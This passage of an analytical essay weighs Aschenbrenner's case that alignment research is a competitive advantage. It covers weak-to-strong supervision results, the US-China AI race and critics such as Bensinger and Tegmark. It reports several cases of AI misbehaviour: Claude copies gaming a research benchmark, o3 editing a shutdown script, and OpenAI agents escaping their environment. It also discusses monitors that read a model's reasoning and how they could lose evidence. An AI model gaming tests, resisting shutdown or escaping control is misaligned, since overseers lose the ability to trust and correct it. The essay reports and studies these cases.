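Aschenbrenner could answer that OpenAI made a mistake, since he was advising laboratories, not predicting what they would do. That is fair, but it makes the essay's appeal to self-interest less useful. A company that waits until distrust blocks its product may not have enough time left to do the research.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The team's best-known research tested one way around the limits of human supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner et al., 2023), which Aschenbrenner wrote with eleven others, studied what happens when a weak AI model supervises a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for a superhuman system. The researchers trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and checked whether it merely reproduced those answers or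 outperformed the weak model.

There is some reason to hope that it does better. If a very capable model is breaking the law, it probably already has a concept of lawbreaking, so the teacher may only need to point to the concept and would not have to teach it. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

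The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model it trains scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Aschenbrenner later summarized the 2023 result as crossing "some (but certainly not all)" of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model. In one pairing, a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4.

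Anthropic's April 2026 study achieved much higher scores on this measure. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a pair of small models. The nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

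Some of the copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries because the experiment was small enough for people to inspect, and it could calculate a PGR only because it knew the correct answers. With a superhuman system, nobody would know them. Anthropic therefore wrote on its Alignment Science blog that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

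In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, depending on the failure. In the test most relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument, Anthropic used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

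These results are the best evidence so far for Aschenbrenner's belief that alignment is an ordinary machine learning problem that can be solved with effort. They are weaker evidence that this effort will give people good reason to trust the systems. Anthropic describes its tests as proxies for real-world misbehavior, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the research. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected advanced systems to eventually stop reasoning in readable English because it is inefficient, and a monitor of this kind would then have much less evidence to use.

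### Is alignment solvable?

Aschenbrenner argues that slow progress on alignment proves little because so little effort has gone into it. This works as a reply to pessimists but gives little reason for optimism, since a problem that few people have tried to solve could still be impossible. He also had some positive evidence, such as an early method for detecting, without human labels, whether a model is being honest.

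A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the companion post rejected the premise, arguing that no AI could be aligned with everyone because people, companies and countries have conflicting interests, and other animals have interests too. The commenter concluded that anyone who claims alignment is solvable should have to show it. Much of this objection doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner's position, since he only wants an AI to do what its operator says. Another commenter replied along similar lines that a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would be an acceptable outcome for humans.

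A third commenter doubted that anyone could verify watertight alignment even with a single person. This is a more serious problem for Aschenbrenner because he asks for a solution that is beyond dispute. Engineers certify bridges and aircraft without proof that they can never fail, but they can learn from the ones that do. Aschenbrenner warns that the first notable failure of a superhuman system could be a catastrophe.

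The commenter who thought alignment unsolvable also worried that belief in a solution might encourage companies to press ahead, and reassure politicians and journalists that clever people are handling the problem. AI would then look convincingly safe without being any safer. If so, a large, well-publicized alignment program could help a developer win trust even if the research failed.

### Consensus as a condition

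In 2023 Aschenbrenner predicted that people would insist on a consensus about safety. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, did so explicitly when they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and once there was strong public support. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how such a ban might work and think it might have to last for decades.

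Scientists are far from such a consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The laboratories kept building AI even though many experts already believed it carried this level of risk, which Aschenbrenner thought society would not let anyone take.

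The statement is also stricter than Aschenbrenner's condition. He expected people to demand confidence before a developer deploys a superhuman system, when researchers could already study it. The signatories want the consensus before anyone builds one, so scientists would have to agree on the safety of a system that nobody could yet test.

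## Alignment as a way to win the race with China

A ban on superintelligence would have to bind China as well as the United States, and Aschenbrenner does not expect such an agreement to hold. He wants the United States to build AGI first. In the 2023 essay he presents alignment as a way to do that. He assumes, without saying so, that winning requires deployment. That assumption looks weaker now, because laboratories get much of the benefit of a new model before they release it. Aschenbrenner also argued in 2024 that superintelligence could decide a conflict before it is widely used.

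### How far behind China is

In March 2023 Aschenbrenner thought China was a few years behind, and that US controls on chip exports might hold it back further. By late 2026 the gap between released models was a matter of months. A LessWrong user commenting on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) compared scores on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. The first American model to beat that score, GPT-5.5 Pro, had come out six months earlier, on 23 April.

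Other estimates fall on either side. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap for models that anyone can download. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published on the same site in November, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage like this is hard to convert into time, since the last few points on a test can take a laboratory a week or a year.

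These figures compare only models that outsiders can test. American laboratories have been holding back some of their best models, so their real lead is probably longer, unless Chinese laboratories are doing the same.

The American lead over China may also be better measured in computing power than in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments. It can also run more AI workers in its economy and military. Parrack considers ways this advantage could fail, such as China pooling its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart.

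In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, people and data, and some comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If, for illustration, a third of China's progress depended on new American models, China would gain only about four months on American laboratories that paused for six. A six-month lead could therefore allow a pause somewhat longer than six months, especially if the laboratories first made distillation harder.

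### Arms-race language

Agrippa, the EA Forum commenter who doubted that the heads of AI companies were China hawks, also objected to talking about AI as an arms race. Agrippa said this was a bad idea whatever conclusion one draws from it, because such talk has a very bad track record with nuclear weapons and other technologies. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, but the warning helped to justify a large buildup.

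Aschenbrenner could answer that the rivalry with China exists whether or not he mentions it, and that he mentions it to get people to fund safety research. But readers can accept the premise about China and ignore the conclusion about alignment. Fear of China, which President Trump has already used to argue against a slowdown, is one of the best reasons an official could have for not blocking a system that people distrust. Persuading people that they are in a race therefore makes them less likely to apply the pressure that was supposed to make alignment an advantage.

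### From permission to a head start

Aschenbrenner's March 2023 essay argues that a developer who solves alignment will be allowed to deploy AGI, and that deployment wins the race. His emphasis changed within days. In his 6 April reply to Tyler Cowen, he described AGI as the most powerful weapon ever made, because it would be like having 100 million of the world's best researchers to help build a bioweapon. He concluded that the United States must beat China, and that it must also have reliable command and control over the weapon, because false alarms nearly started a nuclear war more than once.

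He repeated in the reply that anyone who wants to build AGI, including to beat China, needs a better answer on alignment. The essay had argued that winning depends on safety, but in the reply he also wrote that "All paths to safe AGI flow through American hegemony," which makes safety depend on winning.

Aschenbrenner did not think a treaty to stop AI development would last. In his account, the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement to have no warheads would be unstable, since the first country to cheat could dominate everyone else. He thought a treaty on AI would be unstable too, because better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year. If the main developers stopped, someone else could soon overtake them.

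By June 2024 Aschenbrenner had turned this into a strategy. In the chapter of Situational Awareness on competition with China, he argues that the United States needs a lead of perhaps two years so that it can use part of it for safety. It might delay by six months at a critical point, or move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. If the lead were only two months, he expects the United States would race ahead with no margin for safety. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

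Aschenbrenner's 2023 and 2024 arguments complement each other. Suppose that at the critical moment a country needs *A* months of extra alignment work before it can safely continue, and that it leads its rival by *L* months. It can be both safe and first only if *A* is less than *L*. Investing in alignment early, as he advised in 2023, reduces *A*. Protecting the laboratories' secrets and building more computing clusters at home, as he advised in 2024, increases *L*. If *A* is six months, a lead of two years leaves 18 months to spare, while a lead of two months is four months too short. Judging by released models, the lead today is about six months, which would leave no time to spare. With so small a lead, early alignment research is more valuable than it was when China seemed to be years behind.

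The two arguments do conflict over what happens when the evidence on safety is ambiguous. In the 2023 essay, Aschenbrenner thought that nobody would deploy an AI system if the best answer to whether it was dangerous was "probably not". In the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness, he imagines developers who have seen some worrying behavior and adjusted their methods, but do not fully understand the result. They conclude that they will probably be fine and carry on, partly because China has just stolen their model and is close behind.

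### Winning without deployment

Aschenbrenner also made two claims in 2024 that weaken the link between deployment and winning. First, he thought a lead of only months might be decisive if AI went quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that possessing the first superintelligent systems could be enough "even before being broadly deployed." A government might use them to shut down an enemy's military by hacking. In that case, a country could win while its public was still debating whether to allow the technology.

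Aschenbrenner's main evidence that technology can be this decisive is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. This example favors his argument. The United States also had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars because limited wars depend heavily on how much each side is willing to sacrifice. That willingness would matter less if one side had an advantage large enough to disable the other's nuclear arsenal, which Aschenbrenner thinks is likely.

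Second, he claims that rivalry will force early use. He expects militaries to connect AI to critical systems within a few years, because a country that refused would be at the mercy of one that went ahead. He would prefer to keep superintelligent systems in an isolated laboratory and let the military use only the weapons those systems invent, but he doubts there will be time. If he is right, the strongest pressure in a crisis will be to deploy a system that people do not trust.

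Aschenbrenner worried that China could steal an American model capable of AI research and then move faster by avoiding both sensible precautions and needless delays. If distrust slows only American developers, they have more to gain than their rivals from a convincing alignment solution, but they would gain only if the research took less time than the delays it prevented. It is also uncertain how careless China would be. Chinese authorities published an updated AI safety framework in September 2025 that warns of systems replicating beyond human control, and Aschenbrenner allowed that the Communist Party might stifle AI to protect its own power, though he would not count on it.

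In the meantime, deployment has become less important to the laboratories' own progress. Amodei has said that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. This internal use requires no customers and, in the United States, generally no permit, so a laboratory that cannot release its best model can still use it to build the next one. Its lead could grow even if deployment were blocked for several months, though it could not go without deployment for much longer because the revenue pays for chips.

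Alignment still matters when a developer uses its AI only internally. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer." This supports the essay's looser wording, about the constraint on *making* AGI. But the constraint here is the developer's own fear of losing control. Public distrust can constrain the developer much less, because the public may not know the system exists.

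### Would a laboratory share its solution?

If alignment helps a laboratory win, the laboratory has a reason to keep its methods secret. Aschenbrenner raised this issue in the essay's last footnote but did not resolve it. The physicist Max Tegmark gave one answer in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 criticism of the strategy of racing China to AGI. He challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and said he would not believe any company that claimed to have a secret one. A company that loses the race is better off if the winner controls its AGI than if unaligned machines take over the Earth, so it should want its competitors to have the plan.

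Whether a lab should share its alignment method depends on how bad it thinks a rival's misaligned AGI would be. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to the lab and losing to a rival with an aligned system is worth 20. If the lab keeps its method secret, it has a 60% chance of winning, and a rival that wins has a 50% chance of aligning its system. If the lab shares the method, its chance of winning falls to 50%, but the rival's system will be aligned.

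| | Value of keeping the method secret | Value of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's misaligned AGI is no worse than losing (20) | 68 | 60 |
| A rival's misaligned AGI is a catastrophe (−100) | 44 | 60 |

Tegmark's argument works for a lab that believes in the catastrophe. But Aschenbrenner wrote the essay partly for people who do not, and they would do better by keeping the method secret. Persuading them to invest in alignment as a competitive advantage also gives them a reason not to share the results.

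AI labs still publish a lot of alignment research, which suggests that they do not yet see most of it as a decisive advantage. National rivalry could change this. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wanted the labs locked down so that China could not steal their key algorithms. Those could include alignment methods, since an algorithm that makes a model more obedient often makes it more useful too, as RLHF did.

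### Does safety cost America the race?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much the safety laws then under discussion would slow the United States down. He was not writing about Aschenbrenner's essay. He estimated that the tests these laws required might cost a company $25 million, while training a model such as GPT-6 would cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and he added another 1% for the next round of laws. On these figures, an American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would be about 9.8 times as large.

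Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the salaries of the people who enforce a rule are rarely its only burden. Facebook has about 2,000 legal staff among 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks they slow the company down by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate. He concluded that the answer depends on how AI develops, above all on whether it starts to improve itself so quickly that every month matters. He did not oppose safety work, much of which he considered ordinary engineering that any company would do to make a good product.

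Krishnan's point about hidden costs is convincing, but even ten times Alexander's figure would be small next to the effect of selling advanced chips to China. Alexander cites an estimate that such sales could cut the American advantage in computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. Anthropic took a similar view in May 2026, writing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their lead in computing power. A reader who cares only about beating China would therefore get more from export controls than from alignment research.

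The exchange also raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. If safety rules cost 1% or 2%, a country in a race can accept them, but they are far too light to be the main limit on anyone's progress. Alignment decides the race only if society demands much more safety than it did in 2025.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner applied the phrase "binding constraint" to industrial mobilization instead of alignment. He wrote that industrial mobilization, and perhaps electricity most of all, would limit the largest training clusters. Over the previous decade, China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

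Others have continued to make versions of the 2023 case. In June 2025, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software and research company AE Studio, called alignment urgent in the Wall Street Journal. His article, *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (Rosenblatt, 2025), describes a test of OpenAI's model o3, which in 79 of 100 trials edited a script meant to shut it down. In July 2026 the newspaper published *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. According to AE Studio's *Media & writing* page, the article's thesis is that winning the race and making AI safe "are the same problem", because alignment improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge.

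AE Studio's conclusion is close to Aschenbrenner's, but its reasoning is different. Aschenbrenner thought alignment would be an advantage because society would otherwise block the product, while AE Studio argues that alignment makes the product better. That argument holds even if nobody blocks the product. It applies less well to research that only superhuman systems will need, since that research does little for today's products. AE Studio works on alignment for a living, so it has an interest in the thesis.

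### Whose commands?

When Aschenbrenner was writing about a company and its product, he did not have to say whose commands an aligned system obeys. Whose commands the system obeys matters a great deal when AGI is a weapon, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

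Better alignment techniques would not have settled this dispute, and might have made it worse. A customer whose aims differ from the developer's has more to fear when the developer can steer the model more reliably. The possibility that Claude would obey Anthropic was enough to concern the Pentagon, even if it didn't think Claude would disobey everyone. Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear command and control leaves out this problem, because a company that builds a warhead has no say in how the president uses it.

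In a 2024 footnote, Aschenbrenner distinguished the technical ability to steer a model from the question of what to steer it toward. The distinction is sound, but trust depends on both. Even if a system followed instructions perfectly, a government that objected to whoever gave them could block it, or citizens who objected to the government could fear the system.

### Is there anything to win?

Aschenbrenner's sharpest critics reject the idea that the first country to build superintelligence would win anything. Most of them were responding to the 2024 series or the broader case for racing, but their objections also apply to the essay.

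In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* (2024), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away and that the laboratories were not taking the danger seriously. But he thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to control it in that time, so whoever built it first would have built a "doomsday device". He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit it. He argued that a ban would be easier than Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs several scientific breakthroughs on a deadline and a government that makes almost no mistakes, because a ban only requires governments to forbid something, which they do all the time.

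One commenter traced the disagreement to how likely each side thinks disaster is. If the risk is about 5%, as Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023, losing to China may look like the greater danger. If it is closer to 90%, winning is hardly better than losing. In terms of the earlier calculation, Bensinger thinks that alignment research is unlikely to produce a solution in time and that deploying AGI without one has an enormous negative value.

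Tegmark similarly distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He proposes that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and forbid AGI until a developer can show that it is controllable. Companies would then have a strong incentive to solve the problem, because they could make large profits once they did. Aschenbrenner's essay relies on the same incentive, but expects it to come from a clumsy public reaction rather than a law. Tegmark rejects the race, but his law would make alignment the binding constraint more reliably than that reaction would.

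Other critics think Aschenbrenner gave up on cooperation too quickly. Even if a treaty to stop AGI would be unstable, racing is not necessarily the best alternative. Treating nuclear energy as a national security issue helped defeat early plans to control it internationally. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the 2024 series as a clear statement of the case for racing, and argues that cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits with much less risk.

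By late 2026 the debate had moved from whether to build a lead to how to use it. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal to slow down. Amodei still opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this will not be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. He would have the United States resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.
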